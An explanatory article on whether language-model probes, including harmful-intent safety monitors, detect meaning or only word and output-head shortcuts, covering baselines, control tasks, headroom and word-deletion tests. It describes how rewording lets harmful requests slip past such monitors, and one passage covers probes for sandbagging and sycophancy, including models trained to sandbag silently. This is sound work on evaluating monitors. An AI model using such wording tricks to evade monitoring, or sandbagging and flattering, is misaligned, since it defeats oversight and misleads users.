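# Lexical and output-head shortcuts in language-model probes, and how to tell them from semantic structure

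## What a vocabulary-space probe measures, and three explanations of its success

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the internal activity of a language model. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or, most important for safety, whether a request is harmful. A vocabulary-space probe takes as input the scores that the model's last component gives to every word it could produce next. These scores are appealing because each one belongs to a word that a person can read. If harmful requests raise the scores of "sorry" and "illegal", the model may be representing the harm, but the words of the request or the way the model arranges its vocabulary could also produce this result.

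### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses information from earlier positions and adds its result to each position's vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in detail. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

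After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state, a step called final normalisation, and multiplies it by the *output head*, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token. The score for a token v, called its *logit*, is the dot product of the rescaled state with that token's row, z_v = h · w_v. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities for the next token. The head has many more rows than columns. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 50,257 tokens and hidden states of 768 numbers for GPT-2-small, a small model from 2019, and 128,256 tokens and 4,096 numbers for the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

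The ordinary *linear probe* does not use the output head. To train one, a researcher runs the frozen language model on labelled prompts, records a hidden state h for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · h + b is high for one class and low for the other. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, notes that a few hundred labelled examples are enough, which is why auditors like the method.

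Researchers usually grade a probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, but a monitor also needs a threshold that rarely flags innocent users. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.982 for harmful-intent directions fitted in 12 models. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, those directions caught 79.7% of the harmful ones. A deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30%.

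A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns to describe the same hidden state without labels. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients, a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)), where ReLU sets negative values to zero and TopK keeps only the k largest. Its decoder reconstructs the state as W_dec a + b_dec, and training reduces the squared reconstruction error. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and an SAE feature is a direction together with the rule for when its coefficient is above zero. Zhang and colleagues set k to 32 and used SAEs with as many directions as the vocabulary has tokens. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Because training doesn't use labels for which prompts are harmful, a match between SAE features and a probe could be independent evidence.

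### The classifier, step by step

A vocabulary-space classifier takes a hidden state h at some layer and token position, applies the model's final normalisation and output head to get z = W_U Norm(h), and classifies the prompt from z. At the last layer, z is the model's output logits. Applying the same calculation at an earlier layer is called the *logit lens*, a technique from 2020 that treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one.

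Probes differ in whether they normalise the state before applying the output head. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, follows the standard construction and applies the model's final normalisation at every layer, while the readout in *VASAE* multiplies the raw state by the head. Early states may not yield meaningful vocabulary predictions. In the opening example of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Later readouts, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, first translate the intermediate state towards the form the head normally receives.

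A toy model with two-dimensional hidden states and four tokens is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a harmful request gives h = (7, 1) and a harmless one gives h = (1, 7). Normalisation here divides each state by its root mean square, which is 5 in both cases, leaving (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.4). The logits are then:

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit, harmful request | Logit, harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
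| sorry | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| cannot | (1, −1) | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| sure | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| the | (2, 2) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

There are three common ways to classify from such a column of numbers.

A linear probe can use every logit, with one weight per token. *The First to Know* (2024) trains such a probe on vision-language models, which take an image along with the text. The probe uses the logits for the first token of the reply to predict, for example, whether a question about the image is answerable. Probes on hidden states did about as well from roughly the tenth layer on, and slightly worse in the last few layers. With a full vocabulary, a probe on the logits has tens of thousands of weights, usually many more than there are labelled prompts, though the logits hold no more information than the much shorter hidden state that produced them.

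A probe can instead add up the logits of a list of words chosen in advance. With the list "sorry, cannot", the harmful request in the table scores 4.0 and the harmless one −0.8. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built a detector of this kind for vision-language models. It collected frequent refusal words from the models' replies to harmful prompts, then added any refusal words among the five highest logits at each layer. The score at a layer is the cosine between the logit vector and a vector with a 1 for each listed token and a 0 elsewhere. This equals the sum of the listed logits divided by the norm of the logit vector and by the square root of the number of listed tokens. The detector then combines the scores of several layers. On XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound alarming, it reached AUROCs of 0.868, 0.834 and 0.762 on three models.

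The experimenter chooses the word list, but it also depends on the tokenizer. *J-Anchor* (2026), a defence against attacks that write the opening of the model's reply, tries each seed word capitalized and uncapitalized, with and without a leading space. It keeps only the forms that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token, so two models can end up with different lists. It also separates refusal words from harmfulness words, which seems wise because a rise in "sorry" may mean only that a refusal is coming, and models refuse some harmless requests.

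**The top-ranked tokens.** Here the classifier gets only the highest logits. In the toy model, the top token is "the" for both requests, so it can't distinguish them, but the second token differs. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much the cut-off matters. They asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture, then trained linear probes to recover the object's properties from the logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on the top two logits identified the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for guessing. With about as many logits as the model has layers, roughly 30 to 40, accuracy rose to 0.84, almost equal to the 0.85 from the best hidden state.

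The probe behind that figure used a fixed set of tokens, chosen because they had the highest maximum logits across the training data. It therefore also received the exact logits of tokens that ranked low for a given picture. When the researchers hid every logit outside the top 20 for each reply, colour accuracy was between 0.37 and 0.48. "Top-k logits" can mean either input, so the two should have different names.

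### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose one of these classifiers separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.95. The simplest explanation is a *lexical shortcut*, a rule that predicts the label from which words occur, regardless of what the text means. Harmful and harmless prompts use different words in most datasets, and hidden states contain a lot of information about the input words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) took probes that detect malicious inputs and tested them on XSTest's safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as malicious.

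*Output-head regularities* can make a superficial difference between prompts look like a concept. The output head is the same for every prompt, so it can separate two prompts only if their hidden states already differ. But its rows form clusters of related words, and frequent words share directions of their own. A small shift in the hidden state can therefore move a whole cluster of logits together, even if the shift reflects only how formal or rare the prompt's words are.

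There is good evidence that the head has this much structure. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the rows of the head alone, without running any text through the model. For Pythia-160M, a small research model, the classifiers identified 35 broad dictionary categories, such as nouns for animals, with a median accuracy of 0.874 (chance is 0.5). In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found that distances between vocabulary vectors in two larger models follow human judgements of word similarity. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses the same structure to split any logit into contributions from features that many rows share.

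The head can also change the answer while the state stays fixed. He and colleagues took a hidden state from a very early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, at the end of the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The state favoured "is" with that checkpoint's own head, but "are" with the head from the end of training. The gap between states and head mostly closes later in training, so a finished model should show less of this effect. The toy model shows the same effect without any training. Exchanging the head's rows for "sorry" and "sure" gives both requests a score of 1.6 on the refusal list. The hidden states are as far apart as before, but the list no longer separates them.

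The explanation most people hope for is *semantic structure*, an internal organisation that follows meaning and survives a change of wording. A probe that relied on it would classify a request for the same harmful act as harmful even in slang or wrapped in a story, and would classify an innocent use of "kill" as harmless. Tsatsos provides some evidence for this explanation. The study tested linear probes on types of XSTest prompts missing from their training data, where each safe type had an unsafe counterpart that used the same alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

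The three explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes one thing at a time. In the last two columns below, the experimenter refits the classifier after the change.

| Explanation | New wording, same meaning | Same words, new meaning | Different head | Untrained copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical shortcut | Score falls | Prediction stays the same, wrongly | Little change | Much of the score survives |
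| Output-head regularity | Depends on whether the new words share the old ones' clusters | Prediction follows word groups | Score falls | Score falls |
| Semantic structure | Score holds | Prediction changes with the meaning | Little change | Score falls to the level of a words-only classifier |

Two of these columns need care. A different head is a fair test only if the new matrix preserves the information in the hidden state and the classifier can adapt to it. A fixed word list will fail with almost any other head, whichever explanation is right, because the list works only by selecting particular rows of the original matrix. The other column uses an untrained copy because moving a probe to another trained model is much less informative. Tsatsos applied probes from base models, unchanged, to later models trained from them, and AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. But the later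 models receive the same words, so a lexical shortcut could transfer as easily as a representation of harm.

All three explanations can be partly true of one probe, and probably are for most. Words are evidence of meaning, so a model that represents harm well will still respond to "bomb". The output head and the hidden states also learn together. He and colleagues describe how each training step pulls the correct token's row towards the current hidden state and pushes the other rows away. Some of the structure in the head therefore reflects how the model uses words in context, and it would be odd to call that structure a mere artefact.

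*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses linear probes to predict which capabilities a query calls for. On the ordinary test set, the Llama 3.1 8B probe got every label right for 94% of queries, compared with 83% for a classifier that only counts words. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probe scored 60% and the classifier 39%. The probe lost about a third of its accuracy on these queries, so it had been using surface cues or something close to them. But it still beat the classifier by more than 20 points, which word counts cannot explain.

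The proportions matter a great deal for a safety monitor because the people it most needs to catch can choose their own words. A monitor that depends on trigger words will miss harmful requests in unfamiliar phrasing and wrongly flag innocent users. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that most of the probes it tested flagged requests for advice about a video game in which the player spreads a virus. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

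The remedy depends on the cause. If the probe relies on a lexical shortcut, a developer can collect training prompts in which the alarming words occur in both classes. If the problem comes from the output head, more prompts may not help much, and it is simpler to drop the vocabulary scores and fit the probe directly to the hidden state.

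## Measuring how much the words alone explain

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in vocabulary, so the first step is to measure how well a classifier can separate them without the language model, a score called the *floor*. If a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.93, a probe's 0.95 is weak evidence about anything inside the model. Computing a floor requires little more than the probe's own training and test prompts, so there is little reason to omit it.

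### Classifiers trained on the text

A *bag-of-words* classifier counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, ignoring word order, and fits a logistic regression to the counts. An *n-gram* classifier also counts short sequences of words or characters, which lets it use set phrases, word endings and numbers. A *sentence-embedding* classifier replaces the counts with a vector from a separate pretrained encoder, which tends to place paraphrases close together.

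*Structured but Silent*, the study of which capabilities a query needs, uses all three baselines. Each query has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. On 920 ordinary test queries, the bag-of-words classifier got all three labels right 83.3% of the time, the n-gram classifier 86.0% and the sentence-embedding classifier 84.1%. Because the n-gram classifier beat the more sophisticated sentence-embedding classifier, it is worth running several baselines and keeping the best.

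A probe that clearly beats a bag-of-words baseline must be using more than word counts, but it could still depend on word order or stock phrases. An n-gram baseline covers short phrases but misses patterns that span a whole sentence. A sentence-embedding baseline is harder to interpret because its encoder already captures some meaning. A probe that only matches this baseline may also be using meaning, and one that beats it may not beat a baseline built on a different encoder.

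Probes can also use shortcuts other than the words, such as a passage's position in the text. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled stretches of models' step-by-step reasoning by the operation they performed, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only each stretch's position in the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier based on word counts and 0.937 for the hidden-state probe. For harmful prompts, the shortcuts to check would be length, punctuation and source dataset.

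### Input embeddings and untrained copies

If "slay" never occurs in the training prompts, a text classifier trained on word counts can't use it, while a language model already represents "slay" similarly to "kill". Training a probe on the model's *input embeddings*, the vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer, removes this disadvantage. The embeddings contain what the model learned about words in general, but not how this prompt combines those words. Averaging them over the prompt gives a bag of words in which what the probe learns about one word also applies to similar words.

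This floor can be high. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for the concept of ambition by having GPT-4o write pairs of short texts, one with ambition and one without, that copied the sentence structure of passages from old books. A probe on Llama-3-8B's averaged input embeddings still reached 87% accuracy, while probes on the last token's hidden state at layers 15 and 32 reached only 91% and 92%. Matching the sentence structure left most of the lexical cues in place.

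The floor depends heavily on how one summarises the embeddings. When Abdelwahab and colleagues used only the last token's input embedding, accuracy was close to 50%. Using that as the floor would suggest that the words explain nothing. Averaging can also fail on long texts. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences expressed ambition, the other words diluted the concept in the running average, while the last token's deeper hidden states tracked it. For long prompts, a fairer floor might score each sentence separately and keep the highest score.

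Another floor comes from probing an *untrained copy*, a model with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers still pass information between positions, and a probe can recover the words from their output, so this floor includes whatever the architecture provides before any learning.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested a version of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers, that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the recurrent layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on this version and 96.6% on the second layer of the real model, probably because the task is easy once one knows the word. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe scored 79.9% on the randomized version, 84.5% on the real model's second layer, and 89.7% on its first.

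If a probe scores higher on a trained model than on an untrained copy, training helped. But training also teaches a model which words are rare and which belong together, so the higher score could come from vocabulary alone. Interpreting SAEs trained on untrained models raises a similar problem. The untrained copy also has a random output head, so a fair comparison requires refitting a vocabulary-space classifier to the copy's logits.

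### Control tasks

Even with a good floor, a flexible probe may have learned the task from its training labels without finding much organisation in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to measure this. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Take every word type (each distinct word, however often it occurs) and draw one of the 45 tags for it at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags.
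2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with these labels.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can't do this for words missing from the training data, which limits the control score.

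Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy for an overly flexible probe, did not help.

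Selectivity also differed between the two versions of ELMo that had nearly tied, at 31.4 points for the real second layer and 20.6 for the version with random recurrent layers. The probe on the real layer apparently relied less on recognising individual words.

A control has to reproduce the suspected shortcut. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training texts, tested the resulting probes on the true labels, and saw accuracy fall to about 50%. Almost any probe would fall to that level, because shuffled labels carry no information about the true ones, so the result is not evidence against lexical cues. The 87% accuracy from averaged embeddings shows that those cues were present.

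*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run of the model. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so an obvious shortcut is to predict success from position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

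Harmfulness is a property of a whole prompt, so random labels for individual words must be combined into a label for the prompt. One could give each word +1 or −1 at random and label a prompt by the sign of the total. If a probe learned these labels nearly as well as it learned harm, its score on harm would be poor evidence that it detects anything beyond the words. This check seems especially worthwhile for a classifier with one weight per vocabulary token.

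### The objection to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction behind control tasks, between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They define probing as estimating *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the hidden states reduces uncertainty about the label. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. They contain just as much if every sentence produces different hidden states, which is almost certain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe researchers can train, because it gives the tightest estimate.

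Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best solution is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they ask why anyone should want that, given how much of knowing a language is memory.

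*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity conflicts with other evidence. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on the part-of-speech control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't help with random labels, which may well be wrong because hidden states make it easy to tell which word is which.

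Pimentel and colleagues propose a *control function* instead. It replaces each hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word, and the researcher measures how much information is lost:

gain = H(label | word vector) − H(label | hidden state)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. This is close to the input-embedding floor, expressed in units of information. One comparison tested BERT, a 2018 language model, against fastText word vectors in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

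In theory, the gain cannot be negative, but some of the estimates were, because the probes were imperfect. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in the estimate is the difference between how badly the two probes fit their tasks, so the estimate is good when both fit about equally well.

The objection is right about information, but a safety monitor needs information that a simple classifier can extract from a few hundred examples. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make some facts easier to extract, and say the field should define ease of extraction properly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one measure, which is how compactly a probe can encode the labels. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score. With this measure, researchers don't have to tune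 the probe for selectivity.

A probe can pass a control task and still depend entirely on words. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, trained probes on SAE features from layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.88 with real part-of-speech tags and 0.54 when each word type was assigned a random tag.

The paper also reports macro F1, an average over tags that gives rare tags the same weight as common ones. The control scored 0.42. The text gives 0.97 for the real probe, but this looks like a misprint, because the paper's results table has 0.78 and the gap of "34–37" points described in the text would also put the figure near 0.79.

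Bondielli and colleagues' other baseline was a probe on the input embeddings, which contain no context. It scored 0.88 in accuracy and 0.78 in macro F1, the same as the SAE probe. This suggests that lexical identity plays more than the minor role they infer from the gap. Only the probe on the raw hidden state at layer 30 did better, at 0.92 and 0.84.

The two results are compatible because a control task uses arbitrary facts about words, and real lexical shortcuts aren't arbitrary. Nouns have embeddings near each other, and so do violent words. A simple probe can use these groups with little memorising, so it can have high selectivity without needing context. Control tasks are good for checking whether a probe is too flexible, but input embeddings are the better test for a lexical shortcut.

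### Headroom

Subtracting a floor from a score has an obvious flaw: five points above a floor of 50 are not the same achievement as five points above a floor of 94. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, divides by the room that was left:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best prediction from a declared set of simple inputs, such as character counts. The ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input, and the *headroom* is the distance between the two. A probe's score is the fraction of the headroom it covers, so a probe that only matches the floor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one below the floor scores below 0.

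The ceiling matters because data can become less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for a quantity needed to weight the studies correctly. After a change in the data, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² reflected less informative data rather than a breakdown in the model's representation.

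Garg then computed floors for four well-known probing results, which held up to varying degrees. The first is the 2024 claim by Gurnee and Tegmark that language models represent space and time. Their probes read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2's hidden states. Garg's floor used only sequences of two to four characters from each name, and reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. This is plausible because spelling often indicates the language and so the region. The published probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above that floor, so the claim about space holds up at these scales. It does not hold up for New York City, where the floor was 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37) and the published scores were 0.22 for the 7B model and 0.36 for the 70B model. The boroughs and numbers in the names could fully account for those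 scores.

For a model trained on the board game Othello, the floor labelled each disc by the player who placed it, ignoring later flips that change its colour, and reached an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty scored 0.74, which is −30% of the headroom. A linear probe that classified them as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player to move, scored 0.99 and recovered 92%. The model represents the flips linearly, but a probe trained on black and white labels would miss this.

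Probes for true and false statements gave the most encouraging result. On two datasets of number comparisons, a text classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe scores there mean little. But a text classifier trained on those comparisons scored at chance (0.49) on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status fared worst. They scored 0.94 to 0.98, and an n-gram classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same role-played conversations. A language model had written those conversations to reveal the attributes, so the test could not show whether the probed model represents its users.

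### A worked example

In *Structured but Silent*, the Llama 3.1 8B probe scored 94.0% on the main test, against 86.0% for the n-gram classifier, the best text baseline. With a ceiling of 100%, the probe recovered (94.0 − 86.0) / (100 − 86.0), or about 57%, of the headroom above the baseline.

One of the study's misleadingly worded queries sounds like a request for live inventory data because it mentions a report titled "Current Stock", but the query contains the number it asks for. Across all the misleading queries, the probe scored 60.5% and the best text baseline, which on this set was the bag of words, scored 38.6%. The probe therefore closed about 36% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, or (60.5 − 38.6) / (100 − 38.6).

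The gap grew from 8 points to 22, while the share of headroom shrank. In 100 ordinary queries, the text classifier makes 14 mistakes and the probe makes 6, so the probe avoids 8 of the 14. In 100 misleading queries, the text classifier makes about 61 mistakes and the probe about 40. The probe avoids about 22 of the 61, which is more mistakes but a smaller share. The gap widened because misleading wording lowered the probe's accuracy by 34 points and the text classifier's by 47.

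The same calculation for the study's other models gives a similar pattern, though the fall is much smaller for Qwen:

| Model | Main test: probe accuracy | Main test: share of headroom | Misleading queries: probe accuracy | Misleading queries: share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 57% | 60.5% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 47% | 62.3% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 63% | 60.9% | 36% |
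| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 92.5% | 47% | 58.2% | 32% |

Small errors change the main-test shares a lot because the headroom is only 14 points. The 95% interval for Llama's accuracy runs from 92.5% to 95.4%, which corresponds to 47% to 67% of the headroom even if the baseline is exact. If 3% of the labels were wrong or ambiguous, making the true ceiling 97%, Llama's share on the main test would rise from 57% to 73%. On the misleading queries, it would rise only from 36% to 37%. When the baseline is high, it is better to report the raw scores next to the share.

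The 38.6% floor on the misleading queries comes from text classifiers trained on ordinary queries. The researchers designed the misleading queries to defeat surface cues, so the floor measures how well word rules learned from ordinary queries transfer to them. A text classifier trained on misleading queries might score higher, which would shrink the probe's lead.

### Token identities without token meanings

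In a vocabulary-space classifier, words appear in the output as well as the input. A classifier that uses the scores of "sorry" and "illegal" may or may not benefit from what those words mean. One way to test this is to keep each token's identity and replace its vector with random numbers.

Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, measured this with a detector of false answers. At each step of an answer, the detector receives the model's ten most likely next tokens, their probabilities, and a fixed vector for each token. A small transformer then predicts whether the whole answer is correct. Across three models and three question-answering datasets, adding the token vectors raised the mean AUROC to 79.09%, from 72.09% for an earlier detector that used only probabilities.

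Those vectors were random codes. When Goldshtein and colleagues replaced them with pretrained embeddings from Phi-4-mini, which place related words close together, the detector did 0.2 to 3.2 points worse in all nine combinations. The detector benefited from information about which tokens were the model's candidates, but it didn't need information about how their meanings relate.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers scaled the random codes to unit length but not the pretrained embeddings, and they tried only one set of random codes. Tokens that share a piece of spelling can also share part of their code, so some lexical structure remained. The result also doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant to hallucination. The model's choice of candidates may depend heavily on what the question means, and the detector can learn from its labels which candidates predict hallucination.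 But a vocabulary-space classifier can evidently do well by treating tokens as arbitrary symbols, so finding readable words among its largest weights is poor evidence that it has found a concept.

### What beating the floor leaves open

The floor depends on how good the text classifier is. If *Structured but Silent* had used only a bag of words, Llama's share of the main-test headroom would have been 64%. Adding character sequences reduced it to 57%, and a better classifier might reduce it further. Garg recommends declaring the floor before looking at the probe's score and, where no single baseline is clearly right, reporting a series of increasingly rich ones. This at least prevents researchers from picking a weak baseline that makes the probe look better.

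A baseline can be too strong to help detect shortcuts. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the text contains all the information in the hidden states. A powerful enough text classifier would therefore match any probe. It would probably do so by representing meaning, in which case its success wouldn't be evidence that the probe relied on a shortcut.

On unfamiliar types of XSTest prompts, the linear probes for harm that Tsatsos tested recovered 55% to 75% of the headroom above the best text classifier, one of the better margins among such probes. Part of that margin could still come from better information about individual words. A probe trained on prompts with "kill" can recognise "slay" from its embedding and comfortably beat a bag-of-words classifier, while still following a rule about violent vocabulary. A baseline trained on input embeddings would expose this rule, but not one based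 on a dataset's style or a familiar way of phrasing requests. Removing keywords, or rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, tests for such rules more directly.

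## Changing the words while holding the meaning fixed, and the reverse

Changing the prompts tests for shortcuts more directly than computing a floor does. Experimenters can change the words while keeping the meaning, or change the meaning while keeping most of the words. They build these tests by deleting the words that predict the label, pairing prompts that share words but differ in label, rewording prompts without changing their labels, or training on some words and testing on others.

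### Deleting the predictive words

A typical *lexical ablation* goes like this:

1. Fit a bag-of-words classifier to the training prompts and rank the words by how strongly they predict the label.
2. Delete the highest-ranked words from the test prompts.
3. Run the edited prompts through the language model and apply the original probe to the new hidden states.
4. Repeat with longer lists of words and plot the AUROC against the number deleted.

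In *The Illusion of Intent*, deleting keywords cut the AUROC of linear probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The paper concludes that the probes were counting keywords, and the deleted words clearly drove their scores. But the probes still had information about the label, because an uninformative score gives an AUROC of 0.5. At 0.10, a probe ranks a random malicious prompt below a random benign one 90% of the time, so reversing the sign of its score would give an AUROC of 0.90.

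A probe's ranking of prompts can reverse for trivial reasons. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for each alarming word and 0.1 for every word in the prompt. All prompts have ten words, and only the malicious ones contain alarming words, two each, so malicious prompts score 7 and benign ones score 1. Deleting the alarming words leaves the malicious prompts with eight words and a score of 0.8, while the benign ones still score 1. The AUROC has dropped from 1 to 0, though the two classes now have almost the same score. Predictive words occur mostly in one class, so deleting them changes that class more than the other, and the change can itself become a cue, as the shorter length does here.

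Reversals also occur without deletion. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, trained probes to separate valid statistics from impossible ones, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for its sample. A probe trained on public-health claims and tested on venture-capital claims had an AUROC of 0.00 in both models they examined. They count this as perfect separability because they take the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. That describes the hidden states fairly, but it would overstate how well the probe works as a monitor, because the operator would need labels from the new domain to know that the sign had flipped. This measure also can't fall below 0.5, so even random guessing looks slightly better than chance.

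A bigger problem with ablation is that deleting words can delete the meaning. "How do I build a bomb?" is no longer a harmful request without "bomb", so a probe that followed meaning perfectly should give it a lower score. The edited text is also ungrammatical and probably unlike anything in the probe's training data, and a linear classifier's output on such text may be close to arbitrary. Both the lexical and the semantic explanation therefore predict a drop in AUROC.

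Deleting neutral words helps measure how much of the drop comes from damaging the text. The experimenter removes the same number of words that don't predict the label, matched for part of speech and frequency, and takes equal numbers from both classes. If the AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when predictive words are deleted and to 0.85 when neutral ones are, about 10 of the 35 lost points come from damaged text. The other 25 come from losing the predictive words, including whatever meaning they carried.

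Human readers can help with that remainder by labeling the edited prompts without seeing the originals. The experimenter then keeps the prompts that readers still label correctly. If the probe fails on those, it is missing something a reader can see. If readers score only 60% on the full set, the same score from the probe doesn't by itself show a fault in the probe. Refitting the probe to edited training prompts is also useful, because the original probe may fail even though the hidden states still separate the classes.

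A gentler ablation for a vocabulary-space classifier is to leave the prompt intact and remove the logits of the words it contains. The classifier then can't recognize a request about a bomb merely from a high logit for "bomb". The logits of related words such as "explosive" remain, so this limits little besides the direct copying of words from the prompt.

Ablation can also remove whole passages of evidence. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Some of the text reveals the behaviour, such as instructions in the system prompt to produce it or reasoning that mentions it. Evaluators routinely filter out such text when testing monitors that read only a model's output. Filtering it out for the probes lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

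An experimenter can filter out a passage by deleting it from the model's input, which changes every later hidden state and may stop the behaviour if the passage was causing it. The experimenter can instead keep the input unchanged and exclude the passage's own hidden states from the probe. The behaviour then continues, but hidden states at later positions still hold information about the excluded words.

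The study's other comparison avoids this difficulty by using *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. These ones misbehave without ever putting the behaviour into words. Probes for bias scored 0.58 on the organisms, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, the score dropped from 0.89 to 0.51, which is about what a probe with no usable information would get. However, the comparison changes the model as well as the text, so some of the gap may come from the organisms' extra training.

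### Same words, different labels

Matched-vocabulary pairs avoid damaging the text. The experimenter writes a harmful and a harmless prompt that share the same alarming word and otherwise differ as little as possible, then puts both in the training set or both in the test set. The probe should be scored by how often it ranks the harmful prompt above its harmless partner. If a text classifier does much better than chance on the finished pairs, the matching has failed.

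XSTest is the best-known set of this kind for harmful requests, though it matches types of prompt more than individual prompts. Tsatsos merged its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts into eight groups and held out one group at a time. The probes' lead over the best text classifier, described earlier, appeared in every group for all four base models. The matching was imperfect, since a classifier that used only single words still reached 0.679, presumably because words like "person" and "process" also carry information.

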